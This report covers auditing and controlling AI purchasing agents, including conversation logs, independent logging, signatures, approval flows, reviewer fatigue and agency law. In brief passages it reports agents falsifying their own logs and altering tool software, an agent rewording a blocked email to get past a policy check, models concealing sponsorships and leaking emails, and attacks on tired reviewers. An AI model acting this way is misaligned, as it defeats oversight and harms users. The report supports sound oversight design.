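To find out about the supplier's email, the auditor needs a record of the exchange between the agent's program and the model. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for such records, which includes the user's prompts, the model's replies, each tool call and its result, and the model's written reasoning where the vendor exposes it. In Alice's case, the email would appear as the result of a tool call, and the auditor could see that the model received it before requesting the order.

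*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends more extensive logging, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on an agent's decisions. Influence is difficult to log because a log shows the order of events, and the email could have come before a decision without affecting it. The agent's written reasoning may help, but it can be mistaken, as it was when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real company.

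A better test would use Anthropic's method of rerunning edited transcripts. The auditor could run the agent many times from the same point, with and without the email. If the agent placed the large order only when the email was there, the email probably caused the order. The auditor would need the whole transcript and the same version of the model.

The log should also include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the email that went out can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the rule.

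The conversation and the order will probably be in different systems, so someone has to link them. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that the user's side, the agent and each outside service all write their own records, with a shared identifier for the task. The record of an action would also point back to the conversation that led to it.

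An individual IETF draft from September gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket with no right to cancel. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund. The proposal's sample records are only illustrations.

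*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the full task, personal data and the contents of tokens, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let companies keep the text of a conversation under their own control and send only a hash of it to an outside log.

### Who wrote the log?

Records of what an agent read usually come from the program that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that this program was the only writer of those records in every one. An auditor then has nothing independent to check the record against if an agent falsifies it, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

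Dai and colleagues also tested how well people and models can judge such records. They ran fourteen tasks in five agent programs, then gave the records to a human panel and AI models from three vendors. The readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten. They were much worse at judging the record itself, and the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. The two that named faults most often couldn't tell what a program had left out.

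The researchers then kept a second log, outside the program, of everything that passed between the program and the model. Comparing the two logs revealed both omissions and additions. Zhao reports that the outside log exposed all 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, exposed none of them when applied to the program's own log.

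A hash chain protects only what someone has written down, so it can't detect an email that was never logged. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The auditor can't attribute the fourth to the agent, because a person may have used the same account. If the agent had its own account, the gateway's record might have shown whether the agent sent it.

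Zhao concludes that disproving a claim about an agent is easier than confirming one. Suppose a firm states that its agent sent no emails without approval. An auditor can disprove this by showing that the agent sent a single unapproved email. To confirm it, the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the record, from a source that the agent and its operators don't control. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real logs.

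Alice's company has a second record of the order because the ordering system keeps its own. It may also have a second record of which emails the agent opened, if the mail server logs that. It probably has no second record of the model's replies, unless it logs that traffic separately.

### Signatures and non-repudiation

Non-repudiation means having evidence that stops a party from credibly denying an act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre lists non-repudiation and the integrity of audit trails as gaps for AI agents.

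Suppose the agent signs the $48,000 order with its private key, and the ordering system forwards the signed order to the unapproved firm. The firm can show that someone with that key signed the order and that nobody has changed it since. Alice's company would struggle to deny that the order came from its agent, unless it could show that someone had stolen the key. But the signature doesn't prove that the agent followed its instructions or that Alice wanted the parts, because the program signs whatever order the model requests.

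A signature is much weaker evidence when it supports the signer's own account. The company might produce a signed log to show that a misleading email came first, but the firm could reply that the company controls the key and may have written the log last week. Kühlewind and Birkholz make the same point about agents that record their own actions, which can't by themselves "deliver non-repudiation to a third party".

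They propose two remedies, attestation and a transparency log. Attestation provides evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when it produced a record, which helps to show that the record is authentic. A transparency log accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and it issues a receipt for each entry. If Alice's company had registered its log on the day of the order, it could prove that it hadn't invented the email afterwards. Neither remedy works if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators conspire.

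Signed records don't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks every tool call and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. The system added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply.

**Permission and intention.** A valid delegated token proves permission, but not that Alice intended this particular order.

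A record of Alice approving the specific order would be stronger evidence, depending on which system wrote it. In Zhao's case, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the authorization server had no record of granting permission for it. Kasselman and colleagues say that such a confirmation is not authorization in itself and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. A grant that named the firm and the $48,000 would be strong evidence that Alice's account had approved this purchase, but it wouldn't show whether she had read or understood the details.

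### Retired agents and changed models

An identifier in an old log is useful only if the auditor can find out what it referred to. In the review that Bu quotes, Sheffer asked how long companies should keep the identifiers of retired agents, and in what registry.

Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven sets of laws and industry rules and recommended keeping conversation records for at least 12 months. A company should keep its register of agents at least as long as its logs. Otherwise, an auditor may find the $48,000 order under an identifier that can no longer be traced to a program or a responsible person.

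If a platform reused an identifier, the old agent's orders would appear to belong to its replacement. Carleton's draft rules out reuse. Its audit records use the agent's permanent identifier together with its issuer's, because two issuers could give different agents the same identifier. An agent's display name can change, so nobody should use it to attribute an action. Carleton also notes that a platform has no way yet to tell other systems that it has permanently retired an identifier.

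The opposite problem occurs when the identifier stays the same and the agent behind it changes. Alice's company could replace the model and rewrite the standing instructions, and the agent would still be identified as `reorder-agent`. Replacing the model could matter a great deal, given how much the models Zhang and colleagues tested differed. None of the seven required fields records the model or the prompt. The posture field might include the program's version, but a vendor can change a model on its servers without any change to the program.

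The format proposed by Birkholz and colleagues has a place for the model's version. They also cite a 2025 specification from ETSI, a European standards body, which calls for an "audit log of changes to system prompts or other model configuration". Zhao goes further, arguing that a company can't show it is running the agent it documented unless it also records, for each run, the versions of the tool descriptions and of controls such as approval steps.

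A customer that rents its agent would need the vendor to supply much of this information. Standards may eventually make such requests routine. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, reached a late draft stage in August 2026, and a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September.

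## How does the classification change human oversight?

The usual supervision for each technical class differs mainly in when a person gets involved. That timing matters a great deal for the $48,000 order, because an agent can send it in a moment.

| Class | Usual oversight | Best chance of stopping the order |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Testing, approval of changes, monitoring for faults | Before deployment, if a test included a misleading email |
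| Service account | An owner and periodic access reviews | At an earlier review, if the owner had narrowed the permissions |
| Delegated actor | Instructions, spending limits, escalation, supervision | At the moment of ordering, if a system enforced a limit or required approval |

Testing works well against errors that repeat. A tester who planted a misleading supplier email might have found the weakness before Alice used the agent. Monitoring for faults is less promising, because a single valid order placed through the usual system doesn't look like a fault.

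The owner of a service account, or the sponsor of an agent with a directory entry, oversees whether the agent should exist and what it can access more than the work it does. A sponsor can ask why a purchasing agent has access to payroll files and tell an administrator to remove it. But Microsoft recommends a review only every 6 to 12 months, so the finance department would probably tell the sponsor about an order the agent placed before a review did.

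A manager gives a human delegate instructions, a spending limit and some idea of when to ask. When the delegate is software, the spending limit is the most dependable of these because the ordering system can enforce it automatically. An instruction to ask about large orders works only if the agent follows it, and the models Pochampally tested asked less often while working than when judging the same actions in the abstract. A company that wants a person to decide therefore needs an approval step that the agent can't skip.

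### Approval on a separate device

When an agent requests access that needs a person's confirmation, Kasselman and colleagues want the authorization server either to decline or to ask the user. To ask the user, they suggest a method known as CIBA, which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specified before AI agents were common. For Alice, it would work like this:

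1. The agent's program sends the authorization server a request that specifies the access it wants and identifies Alice. It can add a short "binding message".
2. The server checks the program's credential and returns a reference number with an expiry time, which is two minutes in the specification's example.
3. The server contacts Alice on her phone, where she proves her identity and approves or refuses.
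4. The program asks the server for the result every few seconds, or waits for the server to notify it.
5. If Alice approved, the server issues an access token. If she refused or the time ran out, the program gets an error.

The original examples were a call centre verifying a caller, a bank teller serving a customer at the counter, and a shopper using a phone to authorise a payment at a till. In each case, the person may not control the device that starts the request, so they approve it on one they do control. The binding message appears on both screens so that the person can check that they belong to the same request. The specification's example, `W4SCT`, is enough for that check but doesn't describe a purchase.

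Many agent programs use a simpler approval step, a button in their own window. Kasselman and colleagues don't count a click there as authorization, and want the program to turn it into an approval by the authorization server, for instance through CIBA. The ordering system can't see the agent's window, so if it relied on the click alone, it would have to trust the agent's program to report it truthfully. But some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident altered the software that carried out their tool calls.

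In a review that Bu quotes, Sheffer objects that CIBA may be too narrow because it assumes a separate device, when the agent may already be running on the user's phone. More importantly, ordinary two-factor login guards against an outside attacker, whereas Sheffer is worried about an agent that overreaches. In the purchasing example, Alice is who she claims to be, but her agent may still overreach.

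The separate device still helps against an agent, because the agent can't press a button on a phone it doesn't control. CIBA's bigger weakness is that the agent's program has to start the process, and an agent that already holds a general ordering token can skip it. The draft acknowledges this problem and says that CIBA suits approval at the program's request but not confirmation in the middle of a task. IETF notes from June record some debate over whether to leave such approvals to each application.

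### Approval that the ordering system demands

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the ordering system hold the $48,000 order when it arrives and send the agent a signed description of it, called a challenge. The agent passes the challenge to an application that Alice uses, which sends it to the authorization server. The server obtains approval and issues a token for that one order.

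This answers much of Sheffer's objection. The agent doesn't decide whether to ask for approval, and it can't change the description without invalidating the signature. The person who approves sees the amount and recipient as the ordering system recorded them, and the server must not rely on the agent's description. In the proposal's example of a £5,000 payment, the challenge expires after five minutes and the resulting token after two.

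Someone other than the person who gave the task can be the approver. The authorization server could send Alice's order to her manager for approval, or a request from the overnight security-log agent to its sponsor. A sponsor could then supervise individual actions as well as conduct periodic reviews, even for an agent with no user.

Somebody still has to tell the ordering system which orders to challenge. A rule covering new suppliers or amounts over $10,000 would catch the $48,000 order. It would miss a $9,000 order from an approved supplier, because the system has no record of Alice's $5,000 limit. As of June, the proposal was only a first individual draft.

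### Do people review agents' actions well?

Even a well-designed approval step fails if the person approves a request they should have refused. To test this, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests from an agent, including some about procurement. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to include the raw invoices in the file. The agent then asks permission to send the file, which looks ordinary, to an approved recipient.

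Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

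Volunteers who saw more information clearly made better decisions, though the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Alice's order is simpler than the auditor's file, since the wrong supplier and amount are visible in the request itself. But volunteers using the best screen still approved 7 of 40 violations of that simpler kind. They also knew they were in a study, and half of what they saw was unsafe, so an employee who sees one bad order in a thousand may be less alert than they were.

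Evidence from real products suggests that people become less alert as they review more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An Anthropic test described by the software vendor Hyrax provides more direct evidence. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed steady.

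Anthropic used results like these to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts, and it benefits if customers accept that. The classifier also missed 116 commands. Still, the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after repeatedly clicking "approve". But Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they evidently read plans more carefully than single commands.

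*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that problems with users' review of agent actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without review, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. These reports come from people who had something to report, so they don't show how often approval fails.

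Reviewing finished work is difficult too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to show that an agent's work is sound.

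Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants would catch the hidden defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's run of good work can quickly make people supervise it less carefully.

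Alice has another disadvantage compared with a professional supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. For Alice, this means that each prompt delays the parts she wants.

### How many actions can one person review?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a control that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In its models, which use data on the risk of actions but no human participants, the second control can be less safe because the reviewer tires. At the rate Hossain and colleagues measured, 33 seconds per decision, five requests take less than three minutes and five hundred take more than four and a half hours.

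Agent platforms vary the kind of human supervision they use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks entirely. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change details such as the supplier or amount before it runs, instead of only approving or refusing it. Microsoft argues for sending people only the actions with greater impact or uncertainty.

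Attackers could exploit tired reviewers. The same publication cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear people down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries.

People can also supervise by interrupting. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting suits a long programming job, where a user can notice the agent going wrong and correct it. Alice has no time to interrupt a purchase unless the ordering system holds it.

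The evidence favours using software for whatever a fixed rule can decide. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracked where an agent's data came from and blocked actions that broke the user's policy or that it couldn't assess. It cut completed violations from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. But when the monitor had incomplete records of the agent's actions, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Enforcing Alice's two limits in software would also leave buyers time to consider the unusual orders that no rule covers.

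### Withdrawing an agent's authority

If someone notices the order at 10:05, the company will want to prevent another. The least disruptive option is to stop renewing the agent's credential, but a faulty agent can keep working until that credential expires. Any access token it holds expires separately.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend that systems send each other security warnings, which can shorten the wait. A system that receives a warning must stop relying on old authorization decisions and apply the change without undue delay. However, subscribing is optional, so an ordering system that hasn't subscribed would keep accepting the token. Lombardo and three colleagues have drafted WISE, an extension that adds warnings about workloads, such as a loss of trust in one, to a system that had mainly served human accounts.

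Delegation lets the company intervene more precisely, because the authorization server can cancel Alice's grant and leave her colleagues' grants in place. However, tokens that other agents have already obtained through an exchange may remain valid after the cancellation. If the ordering system recognises only the agent, it can't separate Alice's task from anyone else's.

Cancelling one grant is sometimes not enough. If the supplier sent the same email to every buyer, the company would want to stop the agent for all of them. Disabling the agent's identity does that in one step, but it also interrupts every legitimate order in progress, and an administrator may hesitate to do that after only one bad purchase.

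| Task for the company | Workload identity | Shared service account | Dedicated directory entry | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only Alice's task | Hard, needs a control inside the agent's program | Hard, for the same reason | Hard, for the same reason | Easy, cancel her grant |
| Stop the agent for everyone | Easy, block its identifier | Hard without stopping other programs | Easy, disable the entry | Easy if the agent has its own identity, otherwise cancel every grant |
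| Find a person to consult | Needs a separate register | Often hard | Easy, ask the sponsor | Easy, ask Alice |

Cutting off an agent's access doesn't stop its program, and the model may look for another way in, as OpenAI's agents did. An administrator also has to end the program. If the company rents the agent, only the vendor can end the program, but the company can still set its own systems to reject the agent's tokens.

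Withdrawing authority also doesn't cancel an order that a supplier has already received. Alice's company would have to ask the unapproved supplier to release it from the order, and the supplier might reply that the agent's order was binding.

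## Does the law of agency recognise software as an agent?

If the unapproved supplier says that the company's "agent" placed the $48,000 order, it is using a word with a precise legal meaning. The software is not an agent under the American common law of agency, but a company that supplies an AI agent might be. A federal court in California is considering such a claim against the software company Workday.

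### The test in section 1.01

American agency law comes mainly from the decisions of state courts. Lawyers usually start with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the Restatement isn't binding, but that courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative.

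Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between two persons, the principal and the agent. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, divides the definition into four elements. Suppose Alice's company hires a human buyer called Ben:

1. The principal shows that it wants the agent to act for it. The company does this by giving Ben the job.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf. Ben buys parts for the company, not for himself.
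3. The principal has a right to control the agent. The company can tell Ben what to buy and change its instructions later.
4. The agent agrees. Ben can do this by signing a contract or simply by starting work.

Under the Restatement's comments, the third element, control, can be met even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgement, and a principal keeps its right of control even if it never uses it. A client can't dictate every decision a lawyer makes in court, but the lawyer is still the client's agent. The parties' label doesn't settle whether someone is an agent, so if all four elements are present, Ben is an agent even if his contract says he isn't.

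Australian law also assumes that an agent is a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australia's High Court, which described agency as one person's authority or capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties.

### Authority and loyalty

**Actual authority** covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done, based on what the principal has said or done. If the company tells Ben to spend up to $5,000 with approved suppliers, he has actual authority to place a $4,000 order with one of them. He can probably also agree to an ordinary delivery charge within that limit, although nobody mentioned delivery.

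**Apparent authority** depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose the company makes Ben its head of purchasing and pays for several of his $40,000 orders, then privately cuts his limit to $5,000. If he places a $48,000 order with a supplier who has dealt with him before and hasn't heard about the change, the company will probably have to pay. The supplier's belief must be reasonable and based on something the company did, not just on Ben's own claims.

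A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means approving it afterwards. If the company learned of Ben's order and chose to keep the parts, it would find it hard to argue that he had no authority to buy them.

The **duty of loyalty** requires an agent to put the principal's interests first when acting for them. Cheong and colleagues give the example of an estate agent who steers a client towards a property because it pays a higher commission. Ben would breach the duty if he took a secret payment from a supplier, even if the supplier's price was fair. The company could sue him for any loss and make him hand over the payment. An agent must also work with reasonable care, tell the principal about important facts and obey lawful instructions.

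Apparent authority mainly protects the outsider who deals with the agent, while the duty of loyalty protects the principal. Someone who wants the law to treat software as an agent may therefore want only one of these protections.

### Why a program fails the test

A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement states that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent at common law. It adds, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Alice's purchasing agent is therefore legally a tool, like a fax machine.

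The purchasing agent nearly meets three of the four elements. The company wants it to buy parts, it buys them for the company, and the company can reconfigure it or switch it off. But the definition requires an agent to be a person, and a program, which starts work because someone runs it, can't agree to a legal relationship.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how agency law applies to AI, adds that software can't hold property or lose a licence. A court therefore couldn't enforce a duty against it. If Ben took a bribe, the company could recover the money from him, but it could recover nothing from a program. An access token that names both Alice and the agent doesn't make the software able to consent or pay.

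Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) describes the Restatement's position as the apparent consensus, but notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances. It also notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support, from 2000, and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed.

The first qualification matters more, but better technology alone wouldn't be enough. A model that followed every instruction perfectly would still have no money and no legal capacity to consent. A legislature would have to change that, for example by letting software own assets.

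### The case for judging by function

Some scholars would apply agency rules to software that does an agent's job, whether or not it meets the definition. Fischer argued in 1997, in a passage Kolt quotes, that if someone uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

Scherer (2018) responds to the objection that software is too unpredictable to be an agent. Agency law already accounts for agents using discretion, and sometimes doing the opposite of what the principal told them. Ben might ignore his spending limit too, and the rules on authority exist partly to deal with that. This shows that unpredictability alone doesn't put an AI agent outside agency law, although it doesn't solve the problem of consent.

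The most comprehensive treatment is Chopra and White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They suggest that software could be a "constructive agent". Lawyers use "constructive" for something the law treats as if it existed, so a court could apply some agency rules to software without finding that it had consented.

Applying agency rules is useful because it separates what the user authorised from what the software did. If a company's purchasing software is only a tool, the natural starting point is that the company placed the order itself, and it must rely on other doctrines, such as mistake, to escape the contract. Agency rules would start with whether the company had authorised the order and whether the supplier had good reason to think it had. Those questions are most useful when the software, not a person, chose the supplier.

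Other scholars defend the Restatement's position. Bellia (2001) argued that a relationship between a person and a bot with actual authority would not be recognisable as agency. Bayern (2021) thinks agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected actions by algorithms and adds its own ambiguities.

Chesterman (2021) makes a more serious objection, which is that agency law could leave an outsider with no one to claim against when software exceeds its authority. A principal isn't liable for acts outside the agent's actual and apparent authority. If the agent is human, the outsider may be able to claim against the agent instead. Chopra and White's approach strengthens the case for agency law as software becomes more autonomous, but Chesterman believes that is exactly when agency law stops being useful.

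Chesterman's objection is a strong reason not to apply all of agency law to software, because software can't take on the agent's share of the liability. It is a weaker reason against using only agency law's questions about authority and making a person or company responsible for everything else. Courts could do that without calling the software an agent, and the law on contracts made by software already offers some ways to do it.

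Anthropic, which builds AI agents, told investors it was unclear when an agent's actions would bind its user. In a November 2026 filing for its share offering, which Blycha and colleagues quote, the company said that existing doctrines, including agency, "were developed in the context of human decision-making". Companies list risks generously in such filings, so this is better evidence that the law is uncertain than of how courts will rule.

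### Who is the software working for?

Even if software could be a legal agent, someone would have to identify its principal. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that this is hard because several parties steer the software at once. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the user gives it a task. Under agency law, an agent should normally serve one principal at a time, unless everyone involved consents to another arrangement.

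The paper's examples show how much the answer depends on who offers the service:

| Situation | User's position under agency law |
|---|---|
| A user asks ChatGPT to find the cheapest flights | No agency, because the software only does research |
| A user tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300 | At most a third party dealing with the airline |
| An author hires a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch books | Possibly the agency's principal |

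In the second example, the software follows the user's instructions but represents the seller. A user who thinks of it as "my agent" makes the same mistake as a shopper who thinks a helpful salesperson works for them.

Cheong and colleagues develop the argument by citing a test of 23 language models, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The models also promoted payday loans when their system prompts included instructions to do so. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, and users often can't see it.

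Outsiders can also turn an AI agent against its user. In another study that Cheong and colleagues cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent. Cheong and colleagues compare such failures to a property manager who copies keys for a tenant without the landlord's permission. The manager acts for money or convenience, whereas the software fails partly because it can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading.

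The argument from divided loyalty is sometimes too broad. *Agents Aren't Agents* counts a developer's safety rules among the competing influences, but human agents have outside obligations too. A lawyer who refuses to lie to a court isn't disloyal to the client, and an agent has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction. Cheong and colleagues accept that an AI agent loyal only to its user could be dangerous. A developer can therefore ban an AI agent from helping with fraud without making it disloyal to its user, but an agent that secretly favours the developer's business partners is disloyal.

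Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, uses the term "shadow principal" for a developer with persistent, extensive and partly hidden influence over an AI agent that is supposedly acting for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term for developers, platform providers and advertisers.

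The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which a developer uses prompts and tools that the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. A human buyer with such an arrangement would obviously owe the user a duty of loyalty. But Lee argues that the developer has no recognised role in agency law, so courts lack a clear basis for imposing duties on it.

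Lee and *Agents Aren't Agents* describe much the same problem but propose different remedies. Lee wants to adapt agency law, including the duty of loyalty, to cover developers. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues for new rules that hold providers accountable, instead of forcing software into doctrines made for people. Lee's approach has the advantage of keeping the duty of loyalty, which fits secret commissions very well. But Lee would have to explain how much influence makes a developer a shadow principal, since every developer has some influence over its product.

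### Agency law as a guide for designers

Several scholars use ideas from agency law without asking courts to call software an agent. Kolt calls agency law an "analytic lens" and does not examine how it would apply directly to AI agents. In Kolt's main example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Agency law draws attention to the limits this instruction probably leaves unstated, and to whether the agent needs to report back, seek consent or avoid passing some of the work to others.

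Kolt then finds that the usual methods of managing human agents work poorly on software. An employer can offer a person a bonus, check their work or threaten a penalty. But a bonus may not change how software pursues a goal, people may be unable to monitor software that works very fast, and it is unclear how anyone would penalise it. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

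Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look to engineers to meet it. Much of their proposal relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program makes requests of another. A shop's API can reject a request whatever the agent is trying to do, and Desai and Riedl consider this arguably stronger than the way the law disciplines human agents. They also want AI agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes.

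They find that loyalty is the main part of the legal specification missing from computer science, and they want developers to train models to be loyal. An earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), similarly found that technical ideas of an agent match only some of the legal ones.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic than Kolt. They believe existing technical and legal controls can meet society's needs if training methods keep improving. Their argument is strong for Alice's spending limit, which an ordering system can enforce. It is weaker for conduct that nobody thought to forbid, such as the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged in the Hugging Face incident. Training for loyalty has a different weakness, because the developer decides what loyalty means and, if Lee is right, is also the party with the competing interest.

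Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current software doesn't have intentions as people do. They would therefore hold the people and companies behind the software to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

This approach avoids most of the difficulties with the Restatement test, because nobody has to show that the software consented or felt loyal. *Agents Aren't Agents*, despite its doubts about agency law, points to Ayres and Balkin's approach as an alternative. However, courts would need to decide what reasonable care requires. Cheong and colleagues note that AI agents have no professional baseline like those for brokers or surgeons, and that benchmark scores don't provide one. Objective standards of care are also less suited to conflicts of interest, because a shopping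 agent could carefully choose a good product and still favour its developer's partners.

O'Keefe and several co-authors would place legal duties on AI systems themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons. According to The Regulatory Review, they want developers to design agents for high-stakes work so that they refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the user's goals. That could give designers a clear standard to meet, but it doesn't answer the objection that software has nothing to lose, so someone else would still have to face the consequences of a breach.

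### When the software company is the legal agent

Much of the difficulty with the Restatement test disappears if the legal agent is the company that supplies the software, because a company can consent, hold money and appear in court. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that when a company's AI agent carries out transactions for a customer, the customer could be the company's principal.

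*Agents Aren't Agents* reaches a similar conclusion using the example of an imaginary literary agency, LitAI. The software can't be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests above LitAI's. The only plausible legal agent is LitAI itself, which is fully responsible for what the software does.

The main court test of this idea is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software. He received only rejections, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, relying on federal anti-discrimination laws that also apply to an employer's agents.

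In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the claims that the software had a discriminatory effect proceed.

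Judge Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program only carries out the employer's decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Chang goes through the Restatement's four elements to defend this reasoning. The comparison shows why it matters whether the supposed agent is the software or its supplier:

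| Element | Recruitment software | Workday, on Chang's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's assent | An employer can choose to use it | An employer signs a contract and uploads job postings |
| Action on the principal's behalf | It screens applicants for the employer | It screens applicants for the employer's purposes |
| The principal's control | An employer can configure it or switch it off | An employer can end the contract, change features, audit results and override decisions |
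| The agent's assent | A program can't give it | Workday performs the service |

Control is the most disputed element, because employers can't inspect the rules the software uses to rank people. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control an agent, and needn't understand or direct every judgement. This is persuasive under the Restatement, since a lawyer is a client's agent even if the client doesn't understand the lawyer's reasoning. But it depends on employers having the powers in the table, and confirming that would require checking the contracts and the software's settings.

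Chang distinguishes a tool supplier from an agent by how much of the decision the customer hands over. A company that publishes a model for others to run has accepted no task from them, so it isn't their agent. In a case where a journalist asked ChatGPT a question and judged the answer himself, Chang concludes that OpenAI wasn't his agent either. A harder case is a supplier whose recommendations a recruiter may reject but almost never does. Chang would treat that supplier as an agent, because the recruiter's approval has become a formality.

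Chang also finds support in the similar definitions of "agent" in Judge Lin's order, the plaintiffs' latest complaint and California's 2025 employment regulations. These sources are less independent than Chang suggests, because the complaint and the final regulations both came after the order, and the plaintiffs had good reason to repeat a theory that had already survived in court.

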